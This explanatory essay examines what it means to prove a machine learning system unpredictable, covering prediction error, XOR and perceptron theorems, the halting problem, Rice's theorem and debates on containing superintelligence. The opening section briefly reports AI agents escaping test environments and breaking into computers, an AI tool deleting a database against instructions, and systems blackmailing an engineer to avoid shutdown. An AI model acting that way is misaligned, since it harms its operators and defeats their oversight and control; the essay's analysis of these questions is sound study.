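# Can a Machine Learning System Be Proved Unpredictable?

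## What it means to call a learning system unpredictable

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the program, but not the rules it ends up following, and with a large system they usually cannot work out those rules by examining the finished program. Partly for that reason, people often call such systems unpredictable. They mean several different things by the word, which appears in news reports, safety research and arguments over regulation.

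A typical example is *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning of how unpredictable the technology can be* (Ruwitch, 2026), an August 2026 story from the American public broadcaster NPR about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other computer systems. Ruwitch also described a software company whose AI tool had deleted its entire production database against instructions. He paraphrased Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on AI safety, as saying that AI systems are, like people, extremely complex and "ultimately unpredictable". Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, objected to software that carries out plans written by a language model, because the model's output is "unpredictable and non-normative", meaning that it does not reliably respect human norms. *Artificial intelligence*, a scholarly work by Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), mentions theoretical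 and practical limits on predicting what AI systems produce, and connects those limits to the view that the products can be creative.

Yet Russell also makes predictions about AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference that systems trained to imitate people acquire a drive to protect themselves, and he cited tests in which systems that expected to be switched off had blackmailed the engineer responsible. The two positions are compatible because they concern different targets, meaning the things someone wants to forecast. Forecasting whether a system will delete a particular database on a particular afternoon is probably much harder than forecasting how often it resists shutdown over many tests.

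Ben Recht, also a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the general problem on his blog, argmin, in July 2025. He observed that the famous machine learning papers claim that some Y is predictable from some X, and that a certain method predicts it with a certain accuracy. The image-recognition program AlexNet, for instance, showed that a computer could predict the label of a photograph from its pixels. Recht asked what evidence could prove the opposite, that Y cannot be predicted from X.

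### Forecasting the system and forecasting the world

Y can be the behaviour of the learning system itself. X is then whatever the observer knows, such as the request, the system's past behaviour and perhaps its code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call forecasting what AI systems will do the "prediction problem". They consider it more fundamental to safety than the problem of giving AI the right goals, and they think it may be insoluble, especially for systems more intelligent than the people making the forecasts.

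Y can also be an event in the world that the learning system is used to forecast. Princeton University's course text *Limits to prediction* discusses whether the limits on such forecasts will disappear as datasets and computers grow, or whether some will remain for the foreseeable future.

A learning system can be either what someone is trying to forecast or the tool they use to forecast something else, but a claim of failure has the same logic in both cases. Someone builds a forecasting method from certain information, and the method either reaches a given accuracy or does not. In practice, the cases differ in the evidence that a researcher can collect. An engineer can give an AI model the same request a thousand times, but a researcher can observe each childhood only once.

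### Training, testing and two sorts of error

Suppose a company gives routine jobs to an AI coding agent and wants to forecast whether the agent will finish a job without human help. The company knows in advance only whether the job is short or long. The agent finishes 80% of short jobs and 40% of long ones, and half of all jobs are short, but the company does not know these rates. It has a log of ten past jobs, in which the agent finished all five short jobs and one of the five long ones.

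A predictor is any rule that turns the available information into a forecast. Training a predictor means setting its adjustable numbers so that it fits past cases. The company's predictor has two of these numbers, and the simplest way to set them is to copy the rates in the log, which are 100% for short jobs and 20% for long ones. A large neural network has billions, and its training procedure changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the error. The company also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the predictor has to beat. The usual baseline forecasts the log's average, 60%, for every job.

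The ten logged jobs can't be used to judge the result, because they shaped it. A program that memorised the log would score perfectly on those ten jobs but have no basis for predicting the eleventh. Researchers therefore keep some cases back as a held-out test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one simple trick the field depends on: any method is allowed on the training data, and models are compared on the test data.

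Suppose the company tests the baseline and the trained predictor on a great many new jobs. It counts a finished job as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, then averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Both score 0.24. A predictor that used the true rates would score 0.20, so the length of a job does help in forecasting, but the company might well conclude from the equal scores that it doesn't.

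The arithmetic behind this is short. Take a group of jobs with true rate *r* and forecast *p*. As *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives, the expected squared error is

*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)².

Each outcome misses the forecast by the sum of two gaps, one between the outcome and the true rate and one between the true rate and the forecast. Squaring this sum gives the two squared gaps plus a cross term, which averages to zero because outcomes scatter around the true rate with an average gap of zero. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) call the two averaged squared gaps irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor with the same information would make. Learning error is the additional error from using some other predictor.

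| Forecast | Short jobs | Long jobs | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Trained on 10 jobs | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Trained on 100 jobs | 82% | 38% | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.2004 |
| True rates | 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

More training data or a better training method reduces only the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error requires changing the task, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, either by forecasting something else or by using other information. Suppose the company starts to record whether each job came with written instructions, as half of them do. The agent finishes 100% of short jobs with instructions and 60% of those without. For long jobs, the rates are 70% and 10%. The overall rates for short and long jobs are unchanged, but the irreducible error drops from 0.20 to 0.135.

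So "irreducible" is a poor name for something that adding one variable to the data can reduce. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that statements about predictability are always conditional on an information set, the facts that the predictor may use. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, adds that the kind of data one can collect later also matters, and constructs a case in which no amount of further training data removes an uncertainty that the standard measure classes as reducible. Similarly, a million more log entries that record only job length would leave the company's figure at 0.20.

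Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know how close a forecast is to the best possible accuracy, because nobody can measure chance separately from ignorance. Their argument is persuasive for human lives but less so for a language model, which computes a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Someone with full access to the model can read the probabilities and so knows how much chance is involved in the next step.

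A low score is therefore ambiguous. Lundberg and colleagues use a scale on which 0 means no better than the average of the training data and 1 means perfect prediction. In the example, the best possible predictor scores only 0.17 before the company recorded instructions. A researcher who saw only that score could not tell whether better methods would help. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) also notes that a small gain over the baseline does not mean a target is hard to forecast. If an agent wipes a database once in 10,000 jobs, always forecasting that it won't is right 99.99% of the time but misses every wipe.

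### A fixed program can surprise, and a random one can be steady

A program is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same output. A predictor with the full code, the exact input and enough time can predict a deterministic program's output by running a copy, but other predictors may lack one of the three. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) uses the binary digits of pi as an example. Nothing about them is random, and an algorithm that generates pi forecasts every one correctly. A device with a fixed, finite memory cannot do the same, because any sequence it forecasts without error must eventually repeat itself, and the digits of pi never do. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a stranger case, an idealised pinball machine whose ball obeys exact laws but cannot be predicted in general.

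Good forecasts are possible even when outcomes depend on chance. If the coding agent takes on 10,000 independent short jobs, the number it finishes will fall between 7,920 and 8,080 about 95 times in 100. Nobody can say in advance which jobs will fail, but a manager planning staffing may not need to know.

Language models in use mix the two. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Many models are not deterministic even then, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and models that reason at length before answering usually run at temperatures well above zero. Showing that a model gives different answers to the same question therefore proves that it is not deterministic, but doesn't settle whether someone could forecast the share of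 answers that will be wrong.

### One success against every possible failure

A single working predictor is enough to prove that something is predictable, even if its inventor doesn't explain why it works. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht approvingly quotes a commenter who argues that long proofs and robustness checks are unnecessary in machine learning because a sceptical reader can simply try the code. The whole field relies on this kind of evidence. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best previous score on a shared test. But accuracy figures often fail to carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, so a good score establishes predictability only for cases like those in the test set.

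"Y is predictable from X with error at most *e*" means that some predictor *f* has an error of at most *e*. Denying this means claiming that every predictor has an error above *e*, including methods that nobody has tried or thought of. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in statistics, where any single model gives an upper limit on the best achievable error, but a lower limit must hold for all models at once. The paper also proves how hard it can be to establish a lower limit. Calling a learning system unpredictable therefore means claiming that no predictor of a stated kind, with stated information, can forecast a stated target to a stated accuracy.

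People support claims of unpredictability in three ways, which differ greatly in strength. A theorem covers every predictor in its scope, including those no one has tried. Vyugin, for example, proves that most long strings of zeros and ones allow no forecast much better than a trivial constant one, but the theorem does not establish whether any particular string is one of them.

A conditional proof depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. Cryptographers can show that the output of certain number generators is unpredictable to anyone without the secret key, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. If someone finds a fast way to solve that problem, the proof no longer guarantees unpredictability.

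The third kind of support is a record of capable people trying and failing to forecast the target. Even a long record can mislead. The slides for *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a study of the gap between what a model achieves and what the data would allow, list several plateaus that ended when a new method arrived. In image recognition, the share of images for which all five of a program's guesses were wrong fell from 26.2% to 15.3% in 2012. Anyone who had taken the earlier plateau for the limit of what can be predicted from pixels would have mistaken learning error for irreducible error.

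### Recht's doubts

Recht distrusts both theoretical and experimental arguments for unpredictability. He objects that the theoretical ones depend too much on their assumptions, which practitioners are free to change. His example is XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A simple perceptron, an early kind of learning machine, outputs 1 when a weighted sum *ax* + *by* of the two bits exceeds a threshold *c*. To compute XOR, it needs *a* and *b* each to exceed *c*, so that either bit alone gives 1. It also needs *c* to be at least 0, so that two zeros give 0, and *a* + *b* to be at most *c*, so that two ones give 0. No numbers satisfy all these conditions, because two numbers that each exceed a non-negative *c* add up to more than *c*.

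The proof is correct, but a small change to the perceptron or its inputs is enough to avoid the limitation. A perceptron with an extra layer can compute XOR. The simple one can too if it receives XOR itself as an additional input, or even just the product *xy*, because *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published famous results of this type about perceptrons. According to Recht, people who took those results on trust gave up for decades on an approach that later succeeded.

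Recht objects that a failed experiment in prediction tells us about the attempt rather than about whether prediction is possible. When a paper reports that a language model was bad at some prediction task, a critic can always reply that the procedure was arbitrary, the comparison unfair or the researchers not skilled enough. Every method has endless settings and variants, and a team can try only a few of them. Recht grants that an open competition is more convincing. But when hundreds of researchers failed to predict teenagers' lives accurately in the Fragile Families Challenge, he could still think of explanations other than unpredictability, such as gaps in the data or poorly measured outcomes. He did not reach an answer and asked his readers for theirs.

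His argument against theory is weaker than his argument against experiments. The XOR proof fails as a forecast about machine learning because it covers only one narrow kind of predictor, and engineers could switch to another. Switching doesn't help against a theorem that covers every predictor with a given information set. Engineers would have to obtain more information or forecast something else, and both of those change the claim. An experiment, however, always leaves open the possibility that another method will work.

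## Stating the claim precisely enough to prove

The XOR proof covers one specific kind of predictor, so anyone can check whether it applies to a new method. Most people who call an AI system unpredictable don't specify a kind of predictor, so nobody can say what would prove them wrong.

Suppose an online shop lets a language-model agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, writes a reply and, if it approves the refund, sends an amount to the shop's payment software. Shop policy limits each refund to $200. Someone at the shop says the agent is unpredictable. That claim leaves nine details unspecified, and the table shows one way to specify them.

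| Blank | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the agent approves a request |
| Information set | The message and the order record, but not the agent's code |
| Predictor class | Any computer program |
| Computing budget | One second per request on a laptop |
| Horizon | Requests that arrive over the next month |
| Accuracy | Wrong on at most 5% of requests |
| One system or a class | This agent, in its present version |
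| Worst case or average | Average over the month's requests |
| Does the system see the forecast? | No |

In symbols, the claim is

∀ *f* ∈ *F*(*b*): E[*L*(*f*(*I*), *Y*(*h*))] > *e*.

*F*(*b*) is the set of predictors in the class that stay within the computing budget *b*. *I* is the information, and *Y*(*h*) is the target at horizon *h*. *L* is the score for each forecast, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average score. ∀ means "for every". In words, every program that runs for at most a second per request, and is given only the message and the order record, will be wrong about more than 5% of next month's approvals.

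A worst-case version of the claim replaces the average with the maximum over all requests. It is much easier to prove, because each predictor has to fail on only one request.

If the agent can see the forecast, the target depends on *f*(*I*), and the formula has to show this. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) excludes such cases by requiring a predictor to work without interacting with the system, since interaction might change the outcome being forecast.

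A claim about a class of systems needs a second quantifier, and the order of the quantifiers affects the claim's strength. "Some system defeats every predictor" is stronger than "every predictor is defeated by some system". Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that only the weaker claim is true for sequences of bits generated by a program. Each such sequence has a perfect predictor, which runs the program that generates it. But for any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong, by repeatedly running it on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its prediction. Even the weaker claim fails if the class is small enough. For any *n*, a single predictor can eventually learn every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits generates, although that predictor must itself be at least roughly *n* bits long.

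### Unpredictable to whom

In a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a woman says she can taste whether the milk went into a cup before the tea. The experimenter serves her eight cups, four with the milk first, in an order she should not be able to guess. In *Randomness is Unpredictability*, the philosopher Antony Eagle points out that the order has to be random to her but not to the experimenter, who needs to know it to score her answers.

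Eagle therefore defines unpredictability relative to a predictor. An event is unpredictable for someone if the best method available to them, applied to the evidence they have, gives it a probability below 1. It is random for them if the evidence doesn't change its probability. Suppose the refund agent approves 70% of all requests, and one customer's order record raises the probability of approval to 95%. That approval is unpredictable in Eagle's sense because its probability is still below 1, but it isn't random because the record changed its probability.

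A claim of unpredictability has to specify which prediction methods are available. Eagle rejects a suggestion to allow everyone all computable functions, because real predictors have limited time, memory and patience, and people make forecasts in order to act on them. Abbott and colleagues do allow any algorithm, but they limit the information by listing the measuring devices the predictor may use. An experiment is predictable with those devices if some algorithm, using data from one of them, can make any required number of correct forecasts over repeated runs without ever making a wrong one, though it may decline to answer in some runs. In their main example, the experiment deletes the first *k* bits of an infinite string and the predictor has to name the next one. This is trivial with a device that reads bit *k* + 1, and impossible if no device gives any information beyond bit *k*.

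In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) goes further than either and allows any technology consistent with the laws of physics. The right choice depends on what the claim is for. If the shop wants to plan its staffing, the relevant methods are those its own analysts can use. If it is relying on unpredictability to stop fraudsters from working out which requests will succeed, it needs a much wider class, because fraudsters can use methods the analysts have never heard of.

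### Measuring the best predictor in a class

Once the class is fixed, the best predictor in it provides a measure of predictability. For an infinite sequence of bits *a* and a class *F*, *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* defines

*I*(*a*; *F*) = lim (*m* → ∞) lim sup (*n* → ∞) min (*f* ∈ *F*ₘ) [errors of *f* in the first *n* bits ÷ *n*].

The finite sets *F*₁, *F*₂, … grow until together they make up the whole class. For each set, one finds the predictor with the fewest errors in the first *n* bits, lets *n* grow, and only then moves to larger sets. This order prevents predictors from succeeding by memorisation. For any given million bits, some program has them all stored and can "predict" them perfectly, but while the set is fixed, *n* eventually exceeds the number of bits that any of its members has stored. The resulting error rate lies between 0, for perfect prediction,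 and ½. It can't exceed ½ because the class always includes the two predictors that answer only 0 or only 1.

Xu and colleagues proposed a similar measure for predicting one variable from another in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It measures, in bits, how much better the best predictor in a permitted family does with the input than without it. The penalty for each forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty is one bit if that probability was 50% and zero if it was 100%.

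The measure does not describe the predictor someone actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems that each have one bit of usable information relative to the same family, although one is never wrong and the other is wrong half the time.

### XOR in full

Let the target be the XOR of two independent fair coin tosses, *x* and *y*, written as 0 or 1. The predictor class consists of linear rules, *ax* + *by* > *c*. The contradictory inequalities rule these out, but a different proof in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) shows more clearly why they fail. That proof is for the opposite function, which is 1 when the two bits are equal.

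XOR stays the same when *x* and *y* are swapped, so if the weights *a* and *b* worked, *b* and *a* would work too, and so would their average, *g* = (*a* + *b*)/2, used for both inputs. The rule would then be *g*(*x* + *y*) > *c*, which depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. As this count goes from 0 to 1 to 2, *g* times the count would have to rise above *c* and then come back down, which a straight line cannot do.

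Adding the product *xy* as a third input removes this obstacle, as the four cases show.

| *x* | *y* | *xy* | *x* + *y* − 2*xy* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule *x* + *y* − 2*xy* > ½ is linear in the three inputs *x*, *y* and *xy*, and it is always right. The product *xy* adds no information, because anyone who knows *x* and *y* can compute it. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that, in general, a new feature can make existing information more usable without creating any. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that encryption does the reverse, since the message is still there but a reader without the key can no longer use it.

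How badly linear rules fail without the product depends on the measure of accuracy. The rule *x* + *y* > 0 is right in three of the four cases, while a constant answer is right in two. But if the rule must give a probability and is scored by squared error, no linear formula in *x* and *y* beats a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. This is because a linear formula can only add up the separate contributions of the two bits, and each bit alone leaves XOR at even odds. On Xu and colleagues' scale, rules that turn a weighted sum into a probability get zero bits from *x* and *y*, and one bit when they also receive *xy*.

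### What the perceptron theorems proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines that take a picture made of black and white points as input. Such a machine runs many tests on the picture, weights the results, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Unless the tests are restricted, no limit on what these machines can compute can be proved, because a single test could compute the answer. Two years earlier, they had shown that a linear rule can compute every yes-or-no function of the points if it receives all the products of points as inputs.

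Their impossibility results therefore restrict the tests, for example by limiting how many points each test may depend on. XOR needs tests that depend on two points. Deciding whether the number of black points is odd requires at least one test that depends on every point in the picture. No fixed number of points per test is enough to decide whether a figure is all in one piece for pictures of every size.

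Another restriction limits each test to a small area, and the proof for this case is short. Minsky and Papert start with a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a different change at the right end, so either change alone must push the total over the threshold. No test covers both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases together, and the machine classifies the figure as connected. But the two changes together leave it in two pieces. The figure is connected when exactly one change has been made, so connectedness here is the XOR of the two changes.

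None of this shows that larger neural networks fail. Yet Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that people read the book as proof that the whole neural network approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He was defending his own work, though he admitted that some hostility had gone into it. He also described a network with more than one layer that learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, sums up the misreading as a switch from "single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR" to "neural networks cannot compute XOR", which extends a result about one class of predictors to a larger class.

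The book did encourage them. A commentary, *reading perceptron book*, quotes its "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". Minsky and Papert called this a judgment and asked for research to confirm or reject it, but it appeared beside theorems and seems to have gained some authority from them. Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, attributes the official reading of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules, and to that approach's need for legitimacy. Both explanations are plausible, and neither makes the theorems wrong.

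### Five claims about the refund agent

In the following claims, the agent never sees the forecast, and predictors may use as much computing as they like. The numbers are invented.

*Nobody can forecast the exact wording of a reply more than 1% of the time.* Suppose the agent draws each word at random, its replies are at least 50 words long, and no word ever has a probability above 90% of being drawn next. Any particular reply then has a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the claim is true even for a predictor that has the agent's full code. The claim becomes false if the predictor also has the random numbers used in the draws, because it can then run an exact copy of the agent. A real model often gives one word a probability close to 100%, so the shop would have to measure these probabilities before relying on the claim.

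An employee could refute the claim that *nobody can forecast whether the agent will approve a request better than by always answering yes* without any theory of language models. Suppose the agent approves 70% of requests, so always answering yes is right 70% of the time. The employee notices that the agent nearly always approves when the item came back within 30 days and rarely does otherwise. Forecasts based on that one fact are right 90% of the time on new requests, so the claim is false.

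*Nobody can forecast next month's approval rate to within two percentage points.* This claim is also false while the 70% rate holds, because chance largely averages out over many independent requests, as with the coding agent's 10,000 jobs. But a forecast for next year could be badly wrong if customers discover a phrase that always gets them a refund.

*Nobody can tell from the approval rate alone which requests the agent will approve.* This is true but trivial, because a predictor given only the rate has to make the same forecast for every request, whatever the agent is like.

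*Nobody can forecast whether the agent will ever exceed the refund limit.* This claim is false for a single agent, though it sounds like the most serious of the five. The agent either will or won't exceed the limit, so one of two constant predictors is right, even if nobody knows which one. Abbott and colleagues rule out this kind of luck by requiring repeated success. Here, repetition could mean that many shops each run their own copy of the agent.

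If the payment software rejects every amount above $200, "it won't" is right for all the shops, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the language model. Suppose instead that there is no such check, and each request has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of an excessive refund. Then "it won't" is right for 99% of shops over 1,000 requests, and "it will" is right for more than 99.99% over a million. At around 70,000 requests, neither answer is much better than tossing a coin. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that answers such questions correctly for every possible program, but it doesn't rule out a correct answer for the one program the shop is asking about.

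### Common faults

- The claim names no predictor class. "Unpredictable" then often means only that the speaker could not predict it. Eagle discusses a chess player who cannot foresee a stronger opponent's moves, although the opponent can.
- The information set changes between the proof and the conclusion. A result about customers, who see only the agent's replies, does not apply to an auditor who has its code.
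- "Not exactly" turns into "not at all". Linear rules cannot compute XOR exactly, but they can get three cases out of four.
- The target changes from a detail to a summary. Unpredictable wording does not make the approval rate or the largest refund unpredictable.
- The claim gives no horizon. The same agent can be easy to forecast over 1,000 requests, hard over 70,000 and easy again over a million.
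- "Every predictor fails on some system" becomes "this system defeats every predictor".
- A worst-case proof serves as evidence about typical cases.
- The restrictions on the predictor are so tight that failure is certain whatever the system does.
- A conjecture stands next to a theorem, and readers treat both as proved.

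## Undecidable questions and systems that defy forecasts

Rice's theorem, which came up in the discussion of the refund agent, rests on an older result about a simpler question, whether a program will ever stop once it starts on a given input. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and every input.

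It is often easy to tell whether a program will stop. A program that prints one word stops, and a program that keeps adding 1 to a number does not. It is harder to tell for a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. This program stops exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, so an algorithm that solved the halting problem would also settle that conjecture. Running the program could show that it stops, but not that it never will, because it might run for a thousand years and stop the next day.

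The usual proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that an algorithm *H* takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p* and uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. If *H* answers "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
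3. Run *D* on its own text. If *H* answers that *D* stops, *D* loops forever. If *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way.
4. This contradicts the first step, so *H* cannot exist.

*D* uses a forecaster, *H*, to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. This defeats *H*, but not necessarily other forecasters. Suppose *H* is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. It can't give an answer about whether *D* stops, since either answer would be wrong, so *D* waits for *H* forever. Anyone who follows this argument can therefore correctly forecast that *D* never stops.

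In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the result about stopping extends to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is paying out more than $200 for at least one input.

The proof of the theorem for this property starts with a program *B* that has it, such as one that always pays out $500. For any program *T* and any input *I*, we can write a new program *N* that, whatever its own input, runs *T* on *I*, discards the result, and then behaves like *B*. *N* pays out $500 if *T* stops on *I* and pays nothing otherwise. An algorithm that could determine for every program whether it ever pays out more than $200 could therefore determine whether *T* stops on *I*, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every *T* and *I*.

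The same construction works for any other property in the theorem's scope. If a program that never produces output has the property, *B* must be a program that lacks it, and the two answers are reversed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by reading it.

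### From stopping to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to AI safety. Its program HaltHarm runs *T* on *I*, then runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. *T* has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem.

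To extend the argument from all programs to one AI system, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. Forecasting this one machine on every possible input is then as hard as forecasting every program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, if containing it means letting it act when it will do no harm and stopping it otherwise.

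That definition of containment is very demanding because it forbids errors in both directions. A cautious controller could block every program that has access to HarmHumans. It would wrongly block HaltHarm when *T* never stops, but it would never let HaltHarm do harm. Rice's theorem does not rule out controllers that sometimes block harmless programs. In practice, a cautious controller is hard to build because a useful agent could do harm in many ways, none of them a labelled procedure.

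Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident, "for all practical purposes", that these are not the troublesome cases. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle this. They also allow for approximate methods with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

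A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, and the busy beaver is an example. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and writes at least as many symbols as any other machine that stops and has the same number of states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues used this example, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all and proved that the leading candidate, a machine found in 1989 that runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver.

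### Systems built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but reply that nobody has to build arbitrary programs. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, so an engineer could in principle run the network on each of them and use a second program, the judge, to accept or reject every output.

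Checking every input is possible in theory but not in practice, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ forms. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a method that needs less computation. The judge checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The shop's payment software does much the same when it rejects refunds above $200. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, because someone has to define an acceptable output precisely enough for a program to recognise one.

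A language model normally writes until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore limit the length of the output, so a single answer always ends. But if another program calls the model in a loop and feeds its outputs back in, as agents do, the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that it does. A judge that examines single answers may still miss harm that results from many acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned with its designers' aims, but someone can at least check whether it is.

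A limit on memory also makes halting decidable, even without a limit on running time. A program with *M* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2*ᴹ* possible states. If it is still running after 2*ᴹ* steps, it must have repeated a state, and it will cycle forever. But 2*ᴹ* steps is usually too many to run. A memory of one megabit allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, and even that would take a million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, about 38 years.

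### From all programs to one

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues received wide press coverage, much of which presented it as a proof that nobody can make complex AI safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. A program that prints a single sentence and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

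CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs, since designers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and those reasons make their behaviour partly predictable. The reply is logically right, but its design suggestion is harder to follow with a coding agent, which writes and runs new programs as part of its ordinary work. Its developers would have to limit how long those programs run and what they can access. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

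Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability still applies to finite systems. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can describe a complete run of a computer, step by step. For any machine, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine stops. An algorithm that could decide truth in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

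He concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any fixed finite system. But if the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, as is generally assumed, no method is efficient in the worst case. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search. For the developer of a single system, this computational difficulty is a more serious obstacle than undecidability, although a worst-case result doesn't show that the developer's own system is one of the hard ones.

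| Question | Can one algorithm answer it in every case? |
|---|---|
| Does this network, with a fixed input size and an output limit, ever give a forbidden output? | Yes, by trying every input, but usually far too slowly |
| Does this program, with a fixed memory and no outside input, ever stop? | Yes, by waiting until it stops or repeats a state |
| Is this safety statement true on every possible finite computer? | No, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem |
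| Does this program, with unlimited memory, ever do harm? | No, by Rice's theorem |

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee for all finite computers at once is needed because a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of them. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

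That conclusion does not follow, because someone may still find a proof for a particular system. The theorem also does not apply to rules that always preserve safety. For example, if the refund agent rewrites its own code every night but cannot change the payment software that limits refunds to $200, no refund will exceed that limit.

### A limit on single records

Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem that does apply to single cases. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes it. The theorem concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A very short program can print a million zeros or the first million binary digits of pi.

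If a short program predicts nearly every bit of a record, then the program and a list of its few mistakes form a short description that is enough to reconstruct the whole record. Most strings have no such description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of *n* bits can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Chaitin's theorem implies that this is almost never provable for a particular string. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system proves only true statements, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that the string's complexity is greater than *L*.

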